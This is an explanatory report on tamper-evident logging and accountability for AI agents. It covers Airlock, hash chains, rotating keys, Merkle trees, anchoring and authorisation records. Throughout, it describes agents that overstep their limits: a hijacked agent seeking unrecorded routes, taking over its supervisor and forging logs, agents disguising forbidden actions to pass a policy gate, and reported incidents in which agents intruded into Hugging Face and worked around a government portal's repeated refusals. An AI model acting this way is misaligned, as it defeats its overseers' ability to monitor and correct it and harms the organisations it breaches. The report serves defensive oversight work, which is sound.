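A recorder captures only the actions that pass through it, wherever it runs. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every workload that used tools. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest workloads.

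Let m be the share of an agent's actions that pass through the recorder, k the share of the resulting records that the log keeps, and f the share of those records with enough detail to reconstruct the action. Investigators can then reconstruct

m × k × f

of the agent's actions. With invented values of 95%, 90% and 80%, that is only 68%. The missing actions may also be the most important ones, because a hijacked agent has a reason to look for a route that nobody records.

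*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a tool gateway, proposes two strong ways to close such routes. One is to make the gateway the agent's only exit. The other, which the paper calls stronger, is to keep all credentials on the gateway. A tool that bypasses the gateway would still leave no record, but it could do less harm without credentials.

Operators can measure m and k directly by performing a known set of actions from inside the sandbox, through every route they can think of, and counting how many appear in the log.

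### Airlock's two machines

Airlock runs an agent and its OpenShell supervisor in separate confidential VMs and keeps the log in the supervisor's VM, along with the policies and credentials. Abdollahi and colleagues designed it to withstand an agent that has help from a malicious host.

The agent's VM cannot use a disk or network card independently. It has one channel for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's VM. The processor's firmware lets the two VMs share some memory for these channels and prevents the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host. The supervisor's VM therefore handles the agent's storage and outside connections even if the agent has replaced its own kernel.

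Airlock keeps four kinds of record:

- **Policies:** each file or network policy in use, with a fingerprint, so that investigators can tell which rules applied to a decision.
- **File decisions:** each file request and whether Airlock allowed it.
- **Connections:** each new connection that the agent's sandbox opens, and its destination.
- **Egress:** each connection or name lookup that leaves the supervisor's VM.

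The egress records show what left the computer, while the connection records show only what the sandbox requested. Airlock records every file creation, renaming and deletion, but to save space it combines all the reads and writes on an open file into one record.

The log has less detail than an investigator might want. If the agent opens a customer list and then contacts a permitted site, the log shows both events but not what the agent sent. Airlock doesn't record incoming traffic, so if a web page hijacked the agent, the log won't contain that page. It also can't reliably identify which program in the agent's VM opened a file, because that information comes from a kernel the agent may control. Investigators would still need the agent's own transcript for clues about these missing details.

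### Why some actions wait

By default, Airlock sends a batch of records every two seconds to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service outside the computer that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. When the agent opens a new HTTPS connection, the encrypted kind that most websites use, Airlock sends the current batch immediately and holds the connection until the service confirms the batch. The record has to be safe first because nobody can take back data that has left the computer.

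File accesses go ahead immediately, because file changes stay on storage that the supervisor's VM controls and there are too many file requests to wait for each one. In the researchers' tests, a connection waited 259 milliseconds on average. The busiest run made 236,000 file requests, so delaying each one that long in turn would have added about 17 hours. Queuing their records took 0.16 seconds.

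If the agent later takes over the supervisor's VM too, it can use the credentials, approve its own requests and write false records, so nothing recorded after that point is reliable. But it can't change the records the outside service already holds. The only earlier records it can suppress are those Airlock had not yet anchored, which cover the last few seconds of file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests. It can't hide an earlier HTTPS connection, because Airlock allowed each one only after anchoring its record.

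The outside copy may lack some detail because each entry holds at most 8 kilobytes of records, plus a count of any that didn't fit. If an attacker deletes the local copies, investigators may know, for example, that 500 file records are missing but not what they contained. An agent might be able to exceed the limit deliberately by creating many files.

Name lookups and unencrypted web requests also can't be taken back, but they go out without being held first. An operator can reduce this gap by blocking unencrypted web traffic and refusing lookups for sites not on the allowlist.

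### What Airlock costs

The researchers report that file-system performance fell by less than 15%, the delay on short messages rose by less than 15%, and network bandwidth between the two VMs fell by half or more. The file-system figure excludes programs that wait for each small write to reach the disk, as many databases do. For those programs, throughput fell by 35% and each write took 2.5 times as long.

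Whole tasks slowed less, by 11% with Airlock and the log on. Twelve agent tasks, each run six times, took an average of 85.7 seconds with the agent and supervisor in one VM, 91.4 seconds with Airlock, and 95.0 seconds with Airlock and the log. Most of that time was spent waiting for the model, and Airlock barely affects that wait. Work on the agent's own machine took 33% longer even without the log, so an agent that spends hours compiling software would slow down more.

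The researchers measured all these figures on a development board that imitated the required hardware, and they expect real hardware to be faster. Both setups compared used confidential VMs, so the 11% doesn't include any overhead from moving from an ordinary VM to a confidential one. The measurements cover only speed. The security claims rest on an analysis of the design and on trust in the processor's firmware, which the researchers modified.

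### Separation of duties, and a ledger under load

A log that no agent can alter may still lose records through ordinary software faults. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured this in a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor regularly reviews the log, which the agent can't write to.

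An approval in this system covers the exact contents of the file that will run, and it works only once. Jing added both rules after finding that an agent could change a file after the gate had approved it, or reuse an old approval.

Of 117 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 98.3% succeeded with no controls, 30.8% with the four roles, and 7.7% with both the roles and an operating-system sandbox. These figures count a request for approval as a success for the attacker, on the cautious assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. The sandbox provided much of the protection, so the results don't support relying on separate roles alone. The complete system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

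The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran disguised actions against the real sandbox, five of 66 took effect, a similar rate, but the simulation had predicted none of those five. In one case, an action deleted a file outside the workspace because the sandbox restricted deletions on only one disk.

The ledger recorded every step when actions came one at a time. It did much worse when several programs wrote to it at once:

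| Programs writing at once | Records lost at first | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | None |
| 4 | 21.93% | None |
| 8 | 31.32% | None |

The losses happened without an attack or any warning from the ledger. The tests also produced 12 damaged lines, which the software that reads the ledger skipped without reporting. With the fix, each program locks the file, writes its record in a single operation and waits until the record is on the disk. Each write then takes about 4.5 times as long.

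The ledger also became slower to search as it grew. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines in a month or two. At that size, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching backwards from the newest entry cut this to less than one millisecond. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, so an attacker could slow the system by repeatedly asking about old approvals.

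Jing built the system and the tests, and ran them on one Windows computer for no more than 24 hours at a time. The loss rates probably don't apply to other software, but any organisation whose agents share a log file should check for the same fault.

### When logging fails

If the log stops accepting records, the operator can either stop the agent, which security engineers call failing closed, or let it continue unrecorded, which they call failing open.

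An attacker may cause a logging outage in order to act unrecorded, which is a strong reason to stop a high-risk agent until logging resumes. Suppose an outage lasts an hour, and stopping the agent for that hour costs a company 200 dollars in delayed work. If the agent continues, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it does something harmful, and the missing record would add 500,000 dollars to the cost of sorting it out. The expected cost of continuing is then 50 dollars. If attackers cause one outage in 50, it rises to about 10,000 dollars. An agent that only drafts replies for staff to check can probably continue.

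If the agent stops whenever its log fails, anyone who can break the log can also halt the agent. A sudden stop can also do damage, for example if the agent is halfway through converting a database. The operator can reduce this danger by letting the agent finish or reverse its current step before it stops, provided the supervisor keeps a temporary record of that step.

Airlock's waiting rule is a compromise. If the outside service is unavailable, an agent can't open new HTTPS connections but can keep working on local files. Most agents would soon stall anyway, because they need such connections to reach their model.

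*Tracekit Box* stops the VM if it can't keep a record that a reviewer would need, such as one of credential use or a call to the model. If it loses only the report that a command has finished, it counts the loss and lets the VM continue. When an agent makes more than 20 forbidden connection attempts a second, the system records a total for the excess so that refusals don't fill the log. It also tries to record every gap in the log, because otherwise a reader couldn't tell an action that never happened from one that the system failed to record.

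Under these rules, the operator can lose finished work. If the host program crashes, *Tracekit Box* won't export that VM's record or apply the agent's changes to the original code, even if the changes are good. An operator can run without a signer, but the system then won't apply the unrecorded changes through a host program that keeps records.

The operator also needs to be able to tell whether logging has stopped or the agent is just idle. Airlock writes a record every ten seconds even when the agent is idle, so a longer gap indicates a fault. Someone outside the machine has to watch for these gaps, because an attacker who controls the supervisor could suppress a local alarm.

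A rule to fail closed needs testing like any other boundary. Jing ran 32 tests, each with a deliberate fault such as a missing policy or a ledger that couldn't accept records. Jing had designed the system to fail closed, but it did so in only 28 of the tests (87.5%).

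## Making changes to a log detectable

Even if a recorder is outside the agent's reach, an intruder or a dishonest administrator may later take over the place where its records are stored. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop whoever holds digital records from altering or destroying them. Cryptography can instead make a log tamper-evident, so that anyone who checks it can detect a change.

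### Hash chains

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash. With a good function, nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 32-byte hashes.

In a hash chain, each record has a hash that depends on the record and on the hash before it:

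h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here H is the hash function, r(i) is the record in position i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value.

Suppose a shop's agent issues refunds of 40, 75 and 20 dollars. To keep the arithmetic short, let h(0) = 1, and let H multiply the previous hash by 37, add 91 times the refund, and keep the last three digits. An intruder then changes the second refund in the log from 75 to 15 dollars.

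| Record | Refund in dollars | Hash in the log | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 677 | 677 |
| 2 | 75, changed to 15 | 874 | 414 |
| 3 | 20 | 158 | 138 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 414 for the second record, but the log has 874. If the intruder replaces 874 with 414, the third hash no longer fits, because the recorder computed it from 874. (This toy function would be useless in practice, since a refund of 1,075 dollars gives the same hash as one of 75.)

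The chain fails to reveal two kinds of tampering. An intruder who controls the whole file can also replace 158 with 138, and every hash is then correct for the false record. Computing hashes requires no secret, so a longer chain only gives the intruder's computer more hashes to compute. The intruder can also delete the third record, since the first two records and their hashes still form a valid chain, with no sign that a third existed.

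### Keys that move forward

A secret key makes it harder to recompute the chain. A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag computed from a record and a key, and nobody without the key can produce a correct one. But a permanent key would not help much, because an intruder who took over the recorder would find the key there and could make new tags for the entire log.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described a solution in 1997, which is to keep changing the key and destroy the old ones. For each record, the recorder does three things:

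1. It computes the tag t(i) = MAC(k(i), r(i)).
2. It computes the next key, k(i+1) = H(k(i)).
3. It erases k(i).

The auditor keeps the first key, k(1), on another machine and can compute all the others from it. An intruder who takes over after record 1,000 finds only k(1001), which is enough to forge new records. To forge record 1,000, the intruder would have to compute k(1000) from k(1001), and nobody knows how to reverse a good hash function.

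*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier records. This is useful for agents because their logs often contain secrets.

The protection depends on erasing the keys. If the recorder runs in a virtual machine, a snapshot of its memory may preserve an old key, and anyone who obtains the snapshot can forge every record made since. Operators should exclude the recorder's memory from snapshots and backups.

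The auditor's copy of k(1) is also a risk, because anyone who has it can forge the whole log. In a dispute between two companies, neither would want the other to hold that key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that the auditor can verify the log with a key that can't produce new entries.

Changing the keys doesn't reveal a missing ending. If the intruder deletes records 990 to 1,000, the remaining 989 all have correct tags. One remedy is for the recorder to combine the tags into a single running tag instead of storing each one:

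T(i) = T(i−1) ⊕ MAC(k(i), r(i))

The symbol ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and combining with the same value twice cancels it out. The recorder overwrites T(i−1) with T(i) each time, so the intruder finds only T(1000). To pass off the first 989 records as the complete log, the intruder needs T(989). Recovering it requires cancelling out the tags of the 11 deleted records, which takes keys that the recorder has erased. Deleting the whole log, including the running tag, would alert the auditor, who would find nothing to verify.

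### Tamper-evident logging on a busy computer

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that logs system calls on ordinary Linux computers and uses changing keys and running tags. Many loggers queue records and process them later, so an attacker who gains administrator rights quickly can alter the records of the break-in while they are still in the queue. Nitro prevents this by computing each tag inside the kernel as the system call happens. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs in the kernel, so administrators don't have to rebuild the kernel as they did for two earlier systems.

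If the running tag is wrong, the auditor knows that the log has changed but not where. Nitro therefore saves the running tag periodically, which lets the auditor find a point up to which the log is intact. It encrypts the saved tags, because an intruder could otherwise delete the latest records and put back an older tag. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stores its tags unencrypted and is vulnerable to this attack.

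The researchers ran seven stress tests on virtual machines with 36 processor cores and measured how many records each logger lost:

| Logger | Tamper-evident? | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2 did badly because it relies on Linux's standard audit tool, which discards records when overloaded. The results for eAudit show that adding cryptography to a fast logger can ruin it. Nitro avoids the bottleneck by giving each processor core its own key and running tag. It also shrinks the records, which averaged 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard tool. The paper reports that performance improved 10 to 25 times in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times in tests with everyday software.

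If a tamper-evident log loses even one record after the recorder has added it to the running tag, the check fails, and the auditor may be unable to tell whether an overloaded computer or an intruder caused the loss. Nitro also can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk, and it reveals tampering only after the fact.

A faster version, Nitro-R, drops repeated events before tagging the rest. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial and government systems. I would use it for high-risk agents too, because investigators may need to know how many times an agent opened a file.

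### Merkle trees

An auditor has to work through every record to check a hash chain or a running tag. Crosby and Wallach calculate that proving that a log of 80 million records contains one randomly chosen record would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. Their prototype needs about 3 kilobytes because it arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree.

To build the tree, the logger hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, covers the entire log. Suppose a log has eight records and an auditor wants proof that it contains record 4. The logger supplies that record and three hashes:

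- the hash of record 3;
- the hash that covers records 1 and 2;
- the hash that covers records 5 to 8.

The auditor hashes record 4 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final result equals the root, the log contains record 4 in that position. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other records.

The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in length, so a log of n records needs a proof of about log₂ n hashes. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

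A similar proof can show that a log has only grown. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such proofs, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling define in *RFC 9162*. Suppose an auditor has Monday's root, which covers three records, and Tuesday's root, which covers seven. The logger supplies four hashes: A for records 1 and 2, B for record 3, C for record 4, and D for records 5 to 7. The auditor then checks two equations:

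Monday's root = H(A, B)

Tuesday's root = H(H(A, H(B, C)), D)

A and B appear in both equations, so the first three records must be the same in both versions of the log. If someone had changed record 2 on Monday night, Tuesday's root would depend on a different A, and no single value of A would satisfy both equations. This proof takes at most 21 hashes for a million records.

The tree can also support searches. If the recorder labels every payment, and each hash above a labelled record has the label too, the logger can return all the payments in the log with a proof that none are missing. In the same way, an operator that deletes old records on a schedule can prove that it deleted nothing else. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when the digital signatures were computed elsewhere.

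These proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. If auditors check a random tenth of the roots, an operator who tampers with 50 of them has about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice (0.9⁵⁰), but one who tampers with a single root has a 90% chance. Hiding a serious incident might take only one change, so auditors should check every root for a high-risk agent.

A dishonest operator can also keep two versions of a log and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. Each version can pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that people must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. The customer and the regulator could expose the deception by comparing roots. Alternatively, the operator could be required to publish each root where everyone sees the same one, such as in a newspaper.

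### Anchoring and write-once storage

Publishing the root is one form of anchoring, which means placing a short fingerprint of the log with an independent party. In the refund example, someone outside the shop might have noted the last hash, 158. The chain would end in 138 if the intruder recomputed it, or in 874 if the intruder deleted the third record, and neither would match the noted hash.

An anchor protects only the records made before it. If a recorder makes 50 records a second and anchors the log every five seconds, up to

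50 × 5 = 250

records are unprotected at any moment. If the outside party takes another two seconds to confirm each anchor, the number rises to 350. Anchoring more often reduces the number but costs more. Airlock avoids the problem for new HTTPS connections by holding each one until its record is anchored.

Changing the keys also protects records during this interval. An intruder who breaks in just before an anchor still can't forge the last 250 records, because the recorder has already erased their keys. The running tag would reveal a deletion. Anchoring protects older records if someone finds an old key in a snapshot. The two methods fail in different circumstances, so a high-risk agent's log should have both.

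Neither can bring back a deleted record. To recover one, the operator needs a copy in write-once storage, which accepts new data but blocks changes and deletions, often until a set date. Merkle trees suit such storage because the hash of a completed part of the tree never changes.

The append-only setting in Linux that Pirch and colleagues mention is weaker, because an administrator can turn it off. Some research systems send records to a separate device, where the computer can't rewrite them. Zhao and colleagues consider these systems impractical for cloud services, because they need special hardware and the computer has to wait for each record. A storage service in a different account is easier to arrange, but neither the agent nor the team that runs it should be able to shorten the retention period.

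### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agents' tool calls that combines chains, trees and anchoring. Each record includes the action the model proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

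The recorder adds each record to a hash chain. After every 100 records, in the standard setting, it builds a Merkle tree with root M(t) and links that root to the previous batch:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

It then sends R(t) to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can rewrite it. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches the remaining records. The record contents stay off the blockchain, and each event is encrypted with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private.

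Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Preparing an anchor at the end of each batch took about 30 milliseconds, but a finished product could do this in the background. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

To test the recorder, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only changes to the last record, which no later hash covers. Adding the trees revealed those too. Ten attempts to create two conflicting versions of the log went unnoticed until the researchers also added anchoring, which exposed them all.

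The perfect scores assume the auditor has trustworthy copies of the roots. An intruder who controls the recorder could rebuild the chain and the tree for any records since the last anchor, and the design has no keys that change over time to prevent this. The artificial events are less of a concern for these results, because the hashes work the same way whatever the records contain. The researchers also measured the overhead on 38 events from real coding tasks and found a similar pattern.

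The cost of anchoring depends heavily on the blockchain. The researchers estimated what it would cost to anchor 100,000 events, at one event a second, on Ethereum and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

| Events per anchor | Exposed interval | Cost on Ethereum (dollars) | Cost on the cheaper network (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 68,850 | 22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 13,770 | 4.59 |
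| 100 | 100 seconds | 6,885 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 689 | 0.23 |

They measured the computation each anchor used on a test network but assumed the prices, which fluctuate. At those prices, anchoring a log every five seconds would cost about $40 a day on the cheaper network and about $119,000 a day on Ethereum.

### A blockchain or an independent service

An operator can also anchor its log with an independent service. This could be a timestamping authority, which signs each fingerprint together with its arrival time, or a transparency log like those used for website certificates. Bindschaedler and colleagues think such a service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for an organisation's internal audits.

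They argue for a blockchain because the parties to a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Suppose one company's agent asks another company's agent to do a task, the result causes harm, and the companies disagree about who authorised the task. If each company had anchored its log only with a service it chose itself, the other might not accept that service as neutral. With a public blockchain, anyone who has the records and the proofs can check them, even if the operator has gone out of business.

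A blockchain still requires some trust and preparation. The auditor has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator and get the records from somewhere else, since the blockchain holds only fingerprints. Many cheaper networks rely on a single computer to put transactions in order, so an outage there can delay anchors. An operator can also delay anchors deliberately to have more time to rewrite the log, so someone has to check that anchors arrive on schedule.

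The operator could bribe the people who run an independent service, or an intruder could break into it. Sending each root to two services with different owners would reduce this risk, because an attacker would have to corrupt both.

I think an independent service is the better choice for most organisations. They mainly need to detect tampering by an agent, an intruder or their own staff, and any service that none of these control can help. Companies whose agents work together usually have a contract, which can name a service they both accept. A blockchain makes more sense when agents deal with strangers, because there is no such contract. However, there is little evidence to guide this choice. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against a timestamping authority or a transparency log, and two of the three researchers work at an institute for cryptoeconomics, which may make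 them more favourable to blockchains.

### Records that were wrong from the start

All these methods can show that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when the recorder made it. If the shop's recorder had written 15 dollars when the agent refunded 75, the chain, the tree and the anchor would all have protected the false figure. They also can't reveal an action that never reached the recorder, and Agent Flight Recorder states that completeness is not one of its goals.

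*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes supplementing an agent's tamper-evident log with attestation, in which the computer's hardware produces a signed measurement of the system that keeps the log. An outsider can then check that the system is what the operator claims it is. The paper compares a tamper-evident agent log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, because readers have to trust the crew even if it is careful and honest. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

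Attestation would make it harder for an operator to secretly install a recorder that skips certain actions. But a hijacked agent can send false information to a genuine recorder, so the shop would still have to compare its log with the bank's record of the refunds.

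## Using logs to establish responsibility

An accurate, unaltered log can show that an agent sent money to the wrong account. To decide who is responsible for the mistake, investigators also need to know who asked for the payment, which rules allowed it, and which of several agents introduced the error.

### What each record needs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. Its review of 89 sources found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. The paper describes five layers of authority: the person who starts a task, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents, and the tools that carry it out. An error can enter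 at any layer, so investigators must be able to trace an action back through all of them.

In practice, each record needs six things:

1. The agent's identity and version. The version should cover the model, its standing instructions and the harness, because a change to any of them can change the agent's behaviour.
2. The person or agent that authorised the action, with a link to the record of that authorisation.
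3. The policy in force at the time, identified by its exact version.
4. The action, including details such as the amount and the account.
5. The result, preferably as reported by the system that the action affected.
6. The time, with its time zone, from a clock that the agent can't set.

The recorder has to collect all this as the action happens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently even when the prompt looks identical, so investigators can't count on rerunning the task to find out what happened.

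### A wrong payment

Imagine that Dana, an office manager, asks a planning agent to pay a plumber's invoice for 94 dollars. The planning agent delegates the job to a payment agent, which pays 9,400 dollars. The supervisor's log has three records:

| Record | Time | Who acted | Authorised by | Action | Policy and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | Dana | Her role as manager | Asks for payment of invoice 381, 94.00 dollars | Policy 7 allows the request |
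| 2 | 10:02:40 | Planning agent, version 4.2 | Record 1 | Delegates payment of invoice 381, 94.00 dollars | Policy 7 allows the delegation |
| 3 | 10:03:10 | Payment agent, version 2.1 | Record 2 | Requests a transfer of 9,400 dollars | Policy 7 allows transfers up to 10,000 dollars; the bank confirms payment |

Dana asked for the right amount and the planning agent passed it on correctly. The payment agent seems to have dropped the decimal point. Staff installed version 2.1 the day before, so they repeat the request 100 times on each version in a test environment. Version 2.1 drops the decimal point 12 times and version 2.0 never does, which is good evidence that the update caused the mistake.

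The policy also contributed, because it checked the transfer against a general limit instead of the amount in the delegation. Investigators can therefore clear Dana and turn to the team that released version 2.1 without catching the fault and to whoever approved policy 7. The company needs to have decided beforehand who is responsible for each component, or investigators will use the log to trace the fault to an agent that nobody answers for. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies.

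Removing any one field would stop the inquiry at a different point:

| Missing field | What investigators could no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Which of the agents with access to the bank account made the transfer |
| Agent's version | Whether the update caused the mistake |
| Who authorised it | Whether Dana, the planning agent or the payment agent introduced the wrong amount |
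| Policy in force | Whether the supervisor broke a rule or followed a bad one |
| Details of the action | Where 94 dollars became 9,400 |
| Result | Whether the money left the account |
| Time | Whether the payment came before or after a change to the agent or the policy |

The link to the authorising record is probably the easiest to lose, because each agent may keep a separate log. If the planning agent delegated 40 payments that morning, investigators without the link would have to match delegations to transfers by time and amount. The amounts wouldn't match in this case because the error was in the amount.

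The agencies describe a similar problem in which several agents jointly approve a payment or update a record and the outcome is wrong. Because each agent made only a limited decision and the logs are fragmented, nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies' remedies include a unified audit log of everything that passes between agents and a record of the chain of grants whenever one agent delegates to another.

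The supervisor can build that chain by giving each authorisation a unique number and refusing any delegated request without a valid number. The supervisor should also fill in the authorisation field, because a confused or hijacked agent could name the wrong person.

### When an accurate log misleads

A log can mislead investigators even when all six fields are present and correct. In the agencies' procurement scenario, where an attacker gained the agent's authority through a minor tool, each record would correctly name the agent, the policy that allowed the payment and the amount paid. The authorisation field would refer to the standing permission the organisation gave the agent at deployment.

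Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for someone who lacks it. The log proves that the request came from the procurement agent (authentication), but a valid credential doesn't establish whether anyone entitled to request the payment had done so (authorisation).

Surapani and colleagues recommend tracing both who passed authority to whom and where the content behind a request came from. In the procurement case, the authority trail runs from the organisation to its agent to the payment system, and nothing in it looks wrong. The content trail starts at a minor tool that should not be proposing changes to contracts, so an investigator who sees both trails has a reason to examine that tool.

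The second trail is harder to interpret. An agent may have read 30 documents before it made a payment, and investigators can't prove from the log which of them influenced the model. But they do get a list of documents that could have influenced it, which is much better than a trail that ends at the trusted agent.

An organisation can also narrow its standing permissions so that every contract change must link to a particular person's request. The attacker's changes would then stand out because they had no such link, or because the person named had never made the request. The organisation could also compare the log with suppliers' own copies of their contracts, a check that doesn't depend on the agent's identity.

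### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what an unknown attacker had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the model behind it was still unknown. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

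*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of that account. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. They recovered the actions from the attacker's logs on an outside machine, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. They then matched the actions with logs from Hugging Face's own interface, data-processing machines and containers.

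The agents had administrator rights on that outside machine, so they could have altered or deleted the logs there. The reconstruction is convincing because those logs match Hugging Face's own records. The evidence is weaker for actions that left no trace on Hugging Face's side. Hugging Face also retrieved only some of the agents' logs, and it did so while fighting off the attack. Other victims can't expect to recover such logs, so they need good records of their own.

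Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Hugging Face considered it impractical to review the complete log by hand. AI agents reconstructed the timeline, decoded hidden data, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said this took hours instead of the usual days.

None of this revealed whose agents they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate suspicious activity in their own research environment. The activity had no apparent connection to Hugging Face.

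The connection emerged on 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence. OpenAI had preserved files from an outside account that the agents used for storage, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. If OpenAI had deleted the files to clean up, it would have lost the evidence that prompted the two companies' discussion.

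### Records that nobody read in time

A log helps people respond to an incident only once someone reads it. Hugging Face's AI-based security tools linked several signs of the attack while it was under way, but Tech Wire Asia reports that they did not rate the attack severe enough to alert the on-call staff. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

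The delay was far longer after an OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review of past runs |
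| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI e-mails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff see the e-mail in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |

The agent gained access between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Both dates are correct, so a record needs to include the time zone.

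OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. The first delay is easier to excuse, because OpenAI says its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Better logging would not have shortened the second, since somebody at OpenAI had read the relevant record and written it up by August. The government's National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's e-mail arrived.

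Services Australia might have found the intrusion first. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal repeatedly refused the agent before the agent found a way around. A run of refusals is worth an alert, as it is in a supervisor's log. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. The portal held aggregated statistics rather than patients' medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

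Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 incident until August because its internal search in July had missed a set of runs. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened*, staff found the runs while preparing material to share with METR, an outside organization.

How long an incident goes unnoticed depends on how often someone reviews the log and how much each review catches. If reviews are T days apart and each has a chance d of catching a given incident, the average delay is

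T × (1/d − 1/2) days.

A daily review with a 50% chance of catching an incident finds it after 1.5 days on average. A monthly review with a 90% chance takes about 18 days. For a high-risk agent, a quick daily check is therefore better than a careful monthly one. But these figures assume that each review has an independent chance of catching the incident. A daily search that always skips the same records will never find the incidents in them, so staff should also count the runs they searched and compare that with the total number of runs.

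People can't do all this reading themselves. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes roughly one case for every 120 million transcripts. Reading all 481 million at a minute each would take one person more than 4,000 working years. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend combining automated analysis with human review, but warn that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to extract. Fixed fields help because ordinary software can use them to find every payment that lacks a valid authorisation, without interpreting any text.

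### What laws and guidance require

Most of the existing duties require logs to exist, and few require anyone to protect them from the agent.

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems that it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires their providers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems, and also requires them to monitor how the systems operate. This monitoring duty is the closest the three articles come to requiring anyone to read the logs.

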